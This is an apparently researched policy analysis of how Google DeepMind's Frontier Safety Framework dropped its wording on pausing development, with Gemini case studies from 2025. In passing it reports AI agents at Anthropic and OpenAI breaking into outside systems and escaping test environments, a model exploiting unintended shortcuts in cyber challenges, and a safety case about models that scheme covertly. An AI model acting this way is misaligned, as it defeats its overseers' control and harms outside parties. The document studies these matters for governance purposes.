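Version 2.0 introduces the three councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so Google could also use other bodies. It does not explain how a council reaches a decision, or what happens if two of them disagree. A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) said that Google DeepMind's "Launch Review forum" approves model releases, but version 2.0 does not name that forum. Some of Alphabet's directors sit on another body, the AGI Futures Council, but its role is to offer views and recommendations.

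Google did not commit to publishing response plans, so people outside the company might never learn what a council decided. It aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but only where sharing would help the development of safe AI. If Google decided against a hold because it thought its mitigations were good enough, it would see no unmitigated risk to report.

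### A launch one month away

An invented example shows how these rules fit together. (Google dealt with real alerts in 2025.) A model reaches the alert threshold for cyber uplift on 1 March. Google plans to release it to the public on 1 April, but the safeguards designed for this capability, including a system that detects requests for attack code, won't be ready until 1 June. Google assesses the model and draws up a response plan, and a council approves it. The plan could take any of these courses:

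- Google postpones the launch and stops further training until the safeguards are ready in June.
- It postpones the launch but continues training, and its own engineers use the model in the meantime.
- It launches on 1 April as planned, without a safety case, because it judges that the model has not yet reached the critical capability level.
- It concludes that the model has reached the critical level, and on 1 April releases it only to selected security companies.
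- It reaches the same conclusion but launches to everyone on 1 April with cruder safeguards, such as having the model refuse nearly all questions about hacking. A governance body reviews the safety case for these safeguards and finds it adequate.

Under version 2.0, if Google has concluded that a model has reached a critical capability level, it can't put the model on general release until a governance body has found the safety case adequate.

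Even without the hold sentence, version 2.0 would permit the same five courses and prohibit the same one, because the prohibition comes entirely from the safety-case rule.

Version 1.0 would have given Google fewer options on the same facts. Google could still have launched on time if a more precise test had shown that the model was well below the critical level. But the purpose clause covered any external deployment of a model at that level, so a release to selected security companies would also have needed appropriate safeguards.

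The versions differ more if the deployment safeguards are ready on 1 March but security for the model's weights will take until June. Version 2.0 only recommends a level of security, so Google could release the model in April and keep training it without breaking any rule in the framework, though a cautious council might refuse to approve the launch. Under version 1.0's purpose clause, Google would have had to stop training the model if it would otherwise have passed the critical level before June.

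## The case for and against leaving a hold to discretion

Google DeepMind did not explain in its announcement why it replaced "would" with "may involve". But the framework and its developers' other writing offer reasons for leaving a hold to the company's judgement. These reasons concern the quality of the tests, the different ways of releasing a model, and the behaviour of competitors.

### Imprecise tests

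If Google stopped work at every alert, it would stop a lot of safe work, because it sets the thresholds low enough to give early warning. If every alert delayed work by three months, staff would also have a reason to set the thresholds higher, and warnings would then come later.

An exact numerical rule can also measure the wrong thing. In the policy that METR surveyed in December 2025, xAI's criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. Outsiders can easily check a rule like that, but a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass.

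These are good reasons not to let a single score decide. They are weaker reasons for the word "may", because tests can also make a model look safer than it is. METR warns that evaluations may "significantly underestimate" a model's dangerous capabilities unless testers make a dedicated effort to draw them out. That uncertainty is a reason to stop early. Meta's policy, for example, was to "pause development while we investigate" whether a model that appeared to enable a catastrophic attack really could.

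The argument also applies mainly to the first alert. By the time Google considers a hold, it has estimated how close the model is to the critical level and assessed its mitigations. A rule could apply only after those assessments, and require a hold only if Google had no adequate mitigations and could not rule out that the model had reached the level. Google would still make the judgements, but it would have said in advance which ones lead to a hold.

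### Different deployments

The right response to a dangerous capability depends on who will use the model. Suppose a model is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Engineers at a power company could use it to repair their own systems, while a public release would also give it to attackers. A rule that blocked both uses would deprive the engineers of a useful tool. Google allows for such differences in version 3.0, where it describes its process as "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations to each risk and use case".

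This is a strong argument for letting Google choose its safeguards and its users, but it does not justify letting Google carry on when no available safeguard is good enough. A policy can leave those choices to the company and still restrict it in that situation. Besides its rule on pausing development, G42 wrote that it must restrict deployment if it lacks the necessary deployment mitigations.

The argument is even less relevant to holds on development. If the weights are badly protected, a plan to share the model only with power companies does not make further training much safer.

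### Stopping alone

Google's own argument in the framework is about the need for collective action on security. Applied to holds, it implies that a company that stops alone may put itself at a disadvantage and prevent little harm. In version 2.0, Google made this argument most strongly for the level 4 security it recommended for fully automated AI research. That level is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and in a passage quoted by METR, Google said the level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

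An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose four competitors already have models with a dangerous capability, and each has a 20% chance of having its model's weights stolen within a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one model is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If Google trains a similar model and protects it no better, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A hold by Google alone would avoid about 8 percentage points of risk. If all five companies went ahead but each cut its risk to 5%, the chance would be about 23%.

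If Google gets there first, however, there is no competing model to steal, so going ahead raises the chance of a theft from zero to 20%. A hold would avoid all of that risk until a competitor caught up. The collective-action argument is therefore weakest when Google is in the lead, which is also when a delay would harm it least.

The argument also applies only to harms that other companies' models could cause just as well. A model that acts against its operators while helping to build its successor is a separate danger, which a competitor's carelessness does not reduce. Google might still reply that if it slowed down for safety, less careful companies would do the most dangerous work. It would need evidence each time that competitors would react this way.

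*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down, yet gains by continuing whatever the others do. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no single company could credibly slow down alone because it would risk losing ground to less cautious ones. The workers in the title had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026 that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, also signed it.

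Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disagrees that slowing down has to wait for coordination. In an exchange quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, he wrote that every lab has a "unilateral slowdown button", and that using it slows its competitors too. He presumably meant that companies race partly because their competitors do, so one that slows down gives the others less reason to hurry. It is hard to know how much less, and a company in third place might see a chance to overtake.

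### What Hassabis has said about slowing down

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and was its chief executive until August 2026. He has spoken in favour of a slowdown at least three times this year, always as something companies would do together.

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to a newsletter by the writer Robert Wright quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped companies would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence came close.

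On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test the most capable models before release. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the federal government would oversee the body. If the situation became serious enough, its role could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

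He spoke again in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the 12th urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). By then he was Google DeepMind's chair, having stepped down as chief executive on 5 August (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

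Chang's question set a very easy condition by assuming that every competitor had already agreed. None of the three statements commits Google DeepMind to stop if only some competitors do, or names a capability that would call for stopping. The statements fit the framework's caveat that whether Google adopts the protocols may depend on what other organisations do. They are good evidence that Hassabis would like a coordinated slowdown, but little evidence of whether Google would hold back a particular Gemini model.

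### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, they say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI each publicly agreed with Amodei.

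The plaintiffs also trace the alleged agreement to July. The complaint cites a statement by senior employees about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

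To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that a few public statements amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult. But the suit already matters for a hold that depends on competitors. Google could read other companies' published policies and decide for itself whether to stop, which is the kind of individual decision the plaintiffs accept. It would take a greater legal risk if it asked a competitor to promise a hold in return for its own, though a company worried about losing its lead may want that promise.

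Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies seeking an exemption or regulation. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for either. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, so Google can't count on the government to arrange a joint slowdown soon.

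Two of Google DeepMind's competitors have stopped some work without an agreement. Anthropic paused some of its training after its AI agents broke into outside systems (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2 September 2026). On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. These pauses suggest that a company can stop alone despite competition, but they followed security incidents and do not show that a company would give up a lead for long.

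### What outsiders can rely on

The main objection to "may" is that nobody outside Google can base plans on it. A government, for example, cannot tell whether to prepare for a dangerous release. An employee who thinks the company should have stopped also cannot point to a broken promise.

Competitors are in the same position, which complicates Google's collective-action argument. To see why, suppose Google values the outcome at 3 if it and a competitor both slow down, 1 if both continue, and 0 if Google slows down alone. If continuing while the competitor slows down is worth 4, Google does better by continuing whatever the competitor does, and only outside enforcement will change that. But if it is worth only 2, because Google also fears the consequences of an unrestrained race, Google does best by slowing down whenever it is confident that the competitor will too.

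Hassabis's answer at Davos suggests that he sees Google's position in the second way. If competitors see theirs the same way, the main obstacle is a lack of confidence, and a clear public commitment would help build it. Google has made its own caution depend partly on other companies' promises, but its statement that a response plan "may involve" a hold is a very weak promise that gives competitors almost no grounds for confidence.

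Google's researchers replied in 2024 that doing the work matters more than promising to do it. A company that has repeatedly held back models would deserve more trust than one with a strict policy and no record. But outsiders can learn from a company's record only if they can see it, and Google did not commit to publishing its response plans.

Outside assessments of the framework are of limited help here. In its December 2025 survey, which covers version 3.0, METR checked which of nine common elements each of twelve policies contains and quoted the relevant passages, but did not grade the policies. METR credits Google with conditions for halting both deployment and development, which it defines as commitments to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate mitigations are in place.

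The passage METR quotes from Google does not fit that definition well. METR uses the same text for deployment and development. In it, Google states that it will deem a model's risk acceptable "if, for example" certain conditions are met, but not what it will do if the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's entry, by comparison, contains an instruction to "halt further development" at its highest risk level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

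### The people who decide, and when

Google would normally have to decide on a hold while under pressure to release the model. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, when it has already paid for the training and may have set a launch date. Hassabis wrote in July that developers were in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", and that progress was outpacing their understanding of the technology. Three weeks later Google DeepMind was going through a major restructuring, which Nolan attributed to delayed models and a series of departures, so a council that imposed a hold then would have added to the delays.

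People can also resist a hold for sincere reasons. Irving, who has spent a lot of time talking to Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, wrote that all three are very competitive and think "things are safest if they are the one that gets there first". This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a leader could honestly conclude that stopping is more dangerous than continuing, and a clause that leaves the hold to judgement would allow them to continue.

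The councils that approve response plans belong to the company, and later versions of the framework did not add an outside judge. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a qualitative review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, finds version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall, mainly because of its tracked capability levels and stronger security. But it criticises Google for relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Google wrote that it may engage external parties "as needed", without specifying when, in what role or with what information. It also did not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

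There are sensible arguments for leaving the decision to Google. Its staff know its models better than anyone else, and an outside panel might need weeks to learn what they already know. They also have reasons to be careful, since a disaster caused by a Gemini model would be terrible for Google as well as for the victims. Internal control is also common in the industry. OpenAI's policy, for example, gives its leadership the final decision, including on whether to accept any remaining risk.

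But these replies support giving insiders a large part in the decision, not all of it. Hassabis wants the proposed standards body to have a board with an independent majority, according to Axios. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. He evidently thinks that outsiders can learn enough to judge a model, and that companies should not always make the final decision on their own releases. His plan would have less effect on holds on development, because the tests would come shortly before release.

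### Whether firm promises last

Defenders of discretion can also point out that companies rewrite firm promises when they become inconvenient. Anthropic promised to define its tests for the next level of danger before developing models at the current one. By October 2025 it had dropped the promise, acknowledging that it could not reliably predict which capabilities would come next. Google replaced the word "would" in its framework after less than nine months. If a company will change a strict rule as soon as the rule constrains it, a modest and honest statement of what it might do could be more useful to readers.

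This is a fair warning against treating any voluntary policy as a guarantee. But rewriting a promise leaves evidence, and anyone can compare the first two versions of Google's framework and see that the wording on holds became weaker. If a council considers a hold under a rule that says "may" and decides against it, the public might never learn that it considered one. A company could also make late changes harder, for instance by requiring months of notice or by keeping the old rule for any model already in training.

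Firm promises also require judgement. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, but Nolan reported that the company had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI could therefore leave it unclear whether its pledge applied, even though the pledge itself was clear. But because of the pledge, the experts could at least ask OpenAI whether the threshold had been crossed. If the models had been Google's, they could have asked whether Google was considering a hold, but they could not have argued that its framework required one.

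A clause can allow some discretion but still fix what the company must do if safeguards fall short. In the policy that METR surveyed in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer could approve temporary substitutes for missing safeguards if these gave the same level of assurance. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. Company insiders would still judge the substitutes, but they could not find them inadequate and carry on anyway, as Google's councils could under version 2.0.

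## 2025: what Google did when Gemini models reached alert thresholds

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model it reported as having reached an alert threshold, seven weeks after publishing version 2.0 of the framework. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think followed in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Google's reports on the three models do not mention a hold. Its findings on Gemini 4 in autumn 2026 have since superseded this record, but Google first had to put a response plan into practice in 2025.

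In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Model | Alert thresholds reached | Critical level reached? | Response Google described | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber uplift level 1 | No | More frequent testing, faster work on mitigations | Public from 25 March, before Google disclosed the alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber uplift level 1 and CBRN uplift level 1 | Cyber: no. CBRN: not ruled out at launch; Google later concluded no | Extra CBRN safeguards backed by a safety case, continued frequent cyber testing | Paying subscribers from 1 August |
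| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber uplift level 1 | No | Continued mitigations | November |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the first alert

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking skills on two sets of practice challenges. In the older set, the model has to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. Google built the newer set around skills that real attackers need, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. The hard challenges in both sets are meant for an experienced security professional. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, the March version solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the newer set. In the older set, it solved 1 of 13 hard challenges and 75 of 76 easy ones.

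Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level, because it still failed most of the hard challenges. But the model had passed the alert threshold, and Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months. Google was therefore "putting in place a response plan", which included "testing models more frequently and accelerating mitigations". The card has no further details about the plan.

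An alert threshold is meant to show when more frequent testing is needed. From its tests of Gemini 2.0, Google had judged that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold, Google could no longer assume the same about the next model's cyber skills and had to test them. It repeated some of the cyber tests on the 6 May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, as the earlier version had. For the other risks, Google relied on the March results.

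The other half of the plan, accelerating mitigations, is harder to assess. If Google was doing this, some mitigations were presumably unfinished. The card lists general safety measures, such as filtering and safety training, but no mitigations specific to cyberattacks and no date when Google expected to have them. Google did not say whether it had considered a hold, which version 2.0 left to its discretion.

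Version 1.0 probably would not have required a hold either, because more frequent testing would very likely have counted as one of the "additional protocols" it allowed instead of a hold. Its stricter purpose clause would have mattered only if a later model had been about to reach the critical level.

Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the critical level, so the model did not need an approved safety case for general release. Google kept it in public use and continued to release new versions.

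### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: a critical level Google could not rule out

Deep Think is a reasoning mode that explores several hypotheses at once before answering. Google ran its full set of tests on Deep Think because it differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models. In cybersecurity, Deep Think again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the newer set.

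The more serious finding concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In version 2.0, a model reached the CBRN critical level if it could substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause a mass casualty event. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with the model. They then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought it was substantially more helpful than web search for some stages.

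Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of this expert judgement and the model's general capabilities. Interim results from independent testers were more mixed. The model sometimes gave specific, usable technical help but also made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the critical level, and that it needed further study to decide. It launched the model anyway, with usage limits and measures to block dangerous answers. Software flagged conversations for human reviewers, including weapons experts, to check, and Google could disable the accounts of people who seriously misused the model. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case for these measures before launch.

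Google was more cautious here than version 2.0 required. The rule on safety cases covered models that had reached a critical level, but Google applied it to a model that only might have reached one. Google also had no security reason to stop, since it reported that its protection of the weights already matched RAND's security level 2, which version 2.0 recommended for this capability.

Google released the model before finishing its assessment. This makes sense if the safeguards were strong enough for a model that had reached the critical level, which the safety case was supposed to show. Google summarised the safeguards in the model card but did not publish the safety case. It also withheld details of the threat models to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore could not assess the argument on which the release depended.

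In November, Google reported that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met", but it did not describe the analysis. If the conclusion is right, a hold in August would have kept back a model that was below the critical level, though Google could not have known that at the time.

### Gemini 3 Pro: a harder test and a new yardstick

By November, version 3.0 of the framework had replaced version 2.0. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. The comparison is inexact because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search. The model found unintended shortcuts in two of the challenges it solved, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly, so they counted both as solved.

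Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 out of 12 on the test, too close to the maximum to show the limits of its abilities. Google had expected this and had worked with an outside company on 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google therefore concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and judged it "acceptable for deployment".

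The harder challenges are closer to the risks the framework is meant to address, so it was reasonable for Google to give them more weight. Version 1.0 had also offered more precise tests of this kind as an alternative to a hold. Because Google had a more demanding test, it could class a model as below the critical level even though the model solved almost all the hard challenges in the old test. But Google called the results on the new test preliminary and did not state what score would indicate that a model had reached the critical level.

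Google did not publish numerical values for its other alert thresholds either. In tests of AI research skills, for example, Deep Think averaged 0.96 on a scale that compares a model's work with a good human-written solution, up from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that this was below its alert threshold, but readers could not tell how much of the safety buffer was left.

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro, unlike Deep Think, had not reached the CBRN alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions and about as well on a virology test. Google explained that the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The critical level now required a model to add expected harm "at severe scale", so Google judged the two models against different definitions.

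Outside tests also suggested that Gemini 3 Pro was not very dangerous in this respect. Testers found that its chemical and biological skills might save time for technically trained people but offered little to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. The new definition may well be better than the old one, but the change makes it harder to interpret the end of the alert. An alert can end because the evidence has changed, because the threshold has changed, or both, and Google did not separate the two. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

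Google did not mention a response plan in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It wrote that it would "continue to deploy mitigations" against cyber misuse. It also wrote that its "internal decision making processes" had approved the launch, whereas in the two earlier model cards it had named the Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that decided on releases.

### One delay, and no published response plan

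None of the three documents mentions a hold on deployment or development, or any discussion of one. This is only weak evidence of what happened inside Google, because the company had not promised to report such discussions.

Google came closest to a delay with Deep Think. In May 2025, it wrote in its blog post *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and consult safety experts. It planned to give Deep Think to trusted testers before making it widely available. Google released it more widely on 1 August, to subscribers paying $250 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out powerful creative problem-solving AI model Deep Think* (2025).

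The wait for Deep Think resembles a short hold on external deployment, because Google kept it from most users until it had done more safety work. But Google did not say when it would otherwise have launched Deep Think, and it had only just started testing the mode, so part of the wait may have been ordinary product development. Google also did not suggest that it had stopped training the model or using it internally. This is reasonable evidence that Google will spend extra time on testing before a release, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had finished the tests and still lacked adequate safeguards.

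Google did not publish the response plan for any of the three models in these documents. On its safety page, Google DeepMind directs readers to its safety reports for "mitigation plans", but the reports mostly describe safeguards already in use. An outsider would need to know when Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold, which mitigations were missing and when they were due to check how Google responded to the alert, and it would help to know what Google intended to do if they were late. The model card includes none of this.

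In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what seven developers had disclosed about their leading models. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had eight pages on severe risks, compared with 36 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, 16 for OpenAI's o3 and one for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. It rated Google's account of its cyber tests as highly detailed.

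Anthropic had also published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards it applied when it decided that Claude 4 Opus needed stronger protection against weapons misuse. The report described the threat model and gave evidence that the safeguards worked. Google could presumably have published something similar for Deep Think without giving attackers much help.

### The late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

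The public learned about the first alert well after it could have influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke Google's promises, including one at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for production. Days earlier, however, the company had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

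Google published a short first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, which promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". It added detailed results on 28 April, 34 days after the model's release.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by 60 British parliamentarians, a number that later rose to 63. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of failing to honour the commitments it had signed in Seoul, in particular the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments. The letter asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it.

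A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the statement, which described "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the model to the institute only after the March release.

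The letter was somewhat unfair in calling the card "minimal", since the 28 April version had substantial detail on Google's own tests. Its criticism about outside testing was better supported. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google left direct questions about the institute unanswered in April and published several more documents by June without naming its testers. In its August reply, Google named them but also confirmed that the institute could not have influenced the decision to release the model in March.

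The timing is the main problem for anyone hoping to check a response plan. A reader who thought the cyber alert called for a hold on release could not have argued for one until a month after the release. Google may have completed its own tests in time, as Doshi said, but the card gives no dates for its dangerous capability tests or the alert.

The word "experimental" also matters for the framework, because version 2.0's safety-case rule covered only releases intended for production use. Google did not use the label to avoid this rule, since it judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below the critical level. But it was willing to call the model experimental when anyone could use it for free. The letter's proposed definition of deployment would rule that out, though it would not cover models that only Google's staff can use.

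### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind published one safety case for a Gemini 2.5 model, as a research paper. It was about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and was not directly connected to the cyber or CBRN alerts. Google DeepMind argued that a model needs both great skill at stealth and a basic understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

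Six reviewers examined the case for about a day a week over three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) praised its clear structure and Google's decision to publish the tests. But the reviewers could not determine whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. The model card cited the safety case paper, which suggested that the case had informed the decision, but version 3.0 of the framework, published later, described Google's approach to this risk as exploratory.

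The reviewers also could not tell what the case covered. Google DeepMind had written it for "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant its own laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers found that the test results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use, partly because Google had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could in the tests.

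Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be too demanding if the case was only research. They also had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of what they found missing may exist inside the company. This weakens their criticism of the model's safety more than their point about the decision, since even people with relevant expertise could not establish what role the case had played.

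The review also suggests that outside checking can be slow. Google DeepMind expected the argument in its safety case to hold for models released within about four months. The review took three months and appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. Google had already released Gemini 3 Pro by then.

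## September 2025 and April 2026: the hold sentence goes and acceptance criteria replace it

Google DeepMind dropped the sentence about holds from version 3.0 of the framework, published on 22 September 2025. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, has no such sentence either, and neither version contains the words "pause" or "halt". Both instead contain risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which Google will treat a model's risks as acceptable "for further development or deployment".

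### A removal that nobody announced

In version 3.0, Google deleted only two sentences from the passage on response plans: the hold sentence and the one that introduced it. It kept the next sentence, which said that a response plan might involve extra tests for models still far from a critical capability level, but removed its opening word, "Conversely". The framework still described what Google might do if a warning came early, but no longer what it might do if its mitigations weren't good enough.

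Flynn and colleagues announced version 3.0 with three key updates: a critical level for harmful manipulation, a new approach to misaligned models, and a sharper risk assessment process. They did not mention holds, and the closest they came was a reference to "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". On the same day, SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) covered the manipulation level and the wider use of safety cases, but not the removal of the hold sentence. Version 3.0 has no list of changes, and the list in version 3.1 has six entries, none about holds.

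Outside reviewers did not explain the removal either. METR quoted the new criteria as Google's conditions for halting but did not mention that an explicit sentence had been removed. The GovAI member's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is about the 2026 changes and does not mention holds.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came closest when it found that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" and urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". Its key findings do not specify which wording this refers to. "Pledge" is also a strong word for a sentence that Google's developers did not regard as a commitment.

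Google may have thought the hold sentence was redundant, because a company that decides whether each model is acceptable for further development already has a point at which it can stop. Whether that is a good reason depends on what the acceptance criteria require.

### The acceptance rules in symbols

The first step in version 3.0 is to determine whether a model has reached a critical capability level. If it hasn't, Google DeepMind deems its severe risks acceptable for both development and deployment, with no further conditions. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, the question of a hold could arise earlier, at the alert threshold. In version 3.0, a model between the alert threshold and the critical level passes automatically, although Google still draws up a response plan for it.

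Three letters are enough to set out the rules for a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, such as cyber uplift level 1:

- **M**: Google assesses that its deployment mitigations have brought the risk of severe harm down to an acceptable level.
- **S**: The model's weights have the recommended level of security.
- **E**: Google "otherwise" assesses that the security is adequate.

The rules are then:

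- External deployment is acceptable if M and (S or E).
- Further development is acceptable if S or E.

Google lists the two conditions for external deployment without an "and" between them, but it calls the first "required", so a model presumably has to meet both.

| M | S | E | External deployment | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Yes | No | Yes | Acceptable | Acceptable |
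| No | Yes | Not needed | Criteria not met | Acceptable |
| No | No | Yes | Criteria not met | Acceptable |
| Yes or no | No | No | Criteria not met | Criteria not met |

Only the criterion in the last row could stop training. A model without working safeguards against misuse can stay in training as long as its weights are secure enough. Version 1.0 had tied training to security in the same way, but in version 3.0 Google added E as an alternative to the recommended level.

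### Security below the recommended level

Google gives two examples of how its security could be adequate without reaching the recommended level.

In the first case, its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Suppose the recommended level is 3, Google is at level 2, and a competitor with an equally capable model is also at level 2. Google can then count its security as adequate. If the competitor had the same rule, it could point to Google, and neither company would need to reach level 3. Google does not specify whether it would compare itself with the best-protected model, a typical one or the least protected. To check the comparison, an outsider would also need to know how well the competitor protects its weights.

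The second example concerns open release, which means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Google can accept weaker security if it assesses that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. This makes sense for a model that Google is about to publish, since nobody needs to steal weights they can download. But the condition requires only the assessment, so read literally, it would let Google keep the weights private and still protect them less well.

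Google DeepMind gave earlier forms of both examples in version 2.0, as reasons for adjusting its recommended levels. In version 3.0, however, it dropped the condition that the other models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. They need only be publicly available and have weaker security, so a badly protected model that had already contributed to serious harm could serve as the comparison.

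Google introduces the two examples with "e.g.", so they are not a complete list. In practice, "S or E" means that Google considers its security good enough. Google meets this condition if it reaches the recommended level, and may still meet it if it falls short.

### When competitors' weak safeguards count in Google's favour

Competitors' models can also help Google meet condition M, but only for misuse risks. Google may consider the capabilities and misuse protections of other publicly available models when deciding whether its own deployment mitigations are adequate. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations".

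Suppose another company's model already writes working attack code for anyone who asks. Google is about to release an equally capable model that refuses most such requests but that a determined attacker can trick. Attackers gain very little from the new model, because they would use the other one. Google could therefore accept safeguards that it would have rejected if its model had been the first with this capability.

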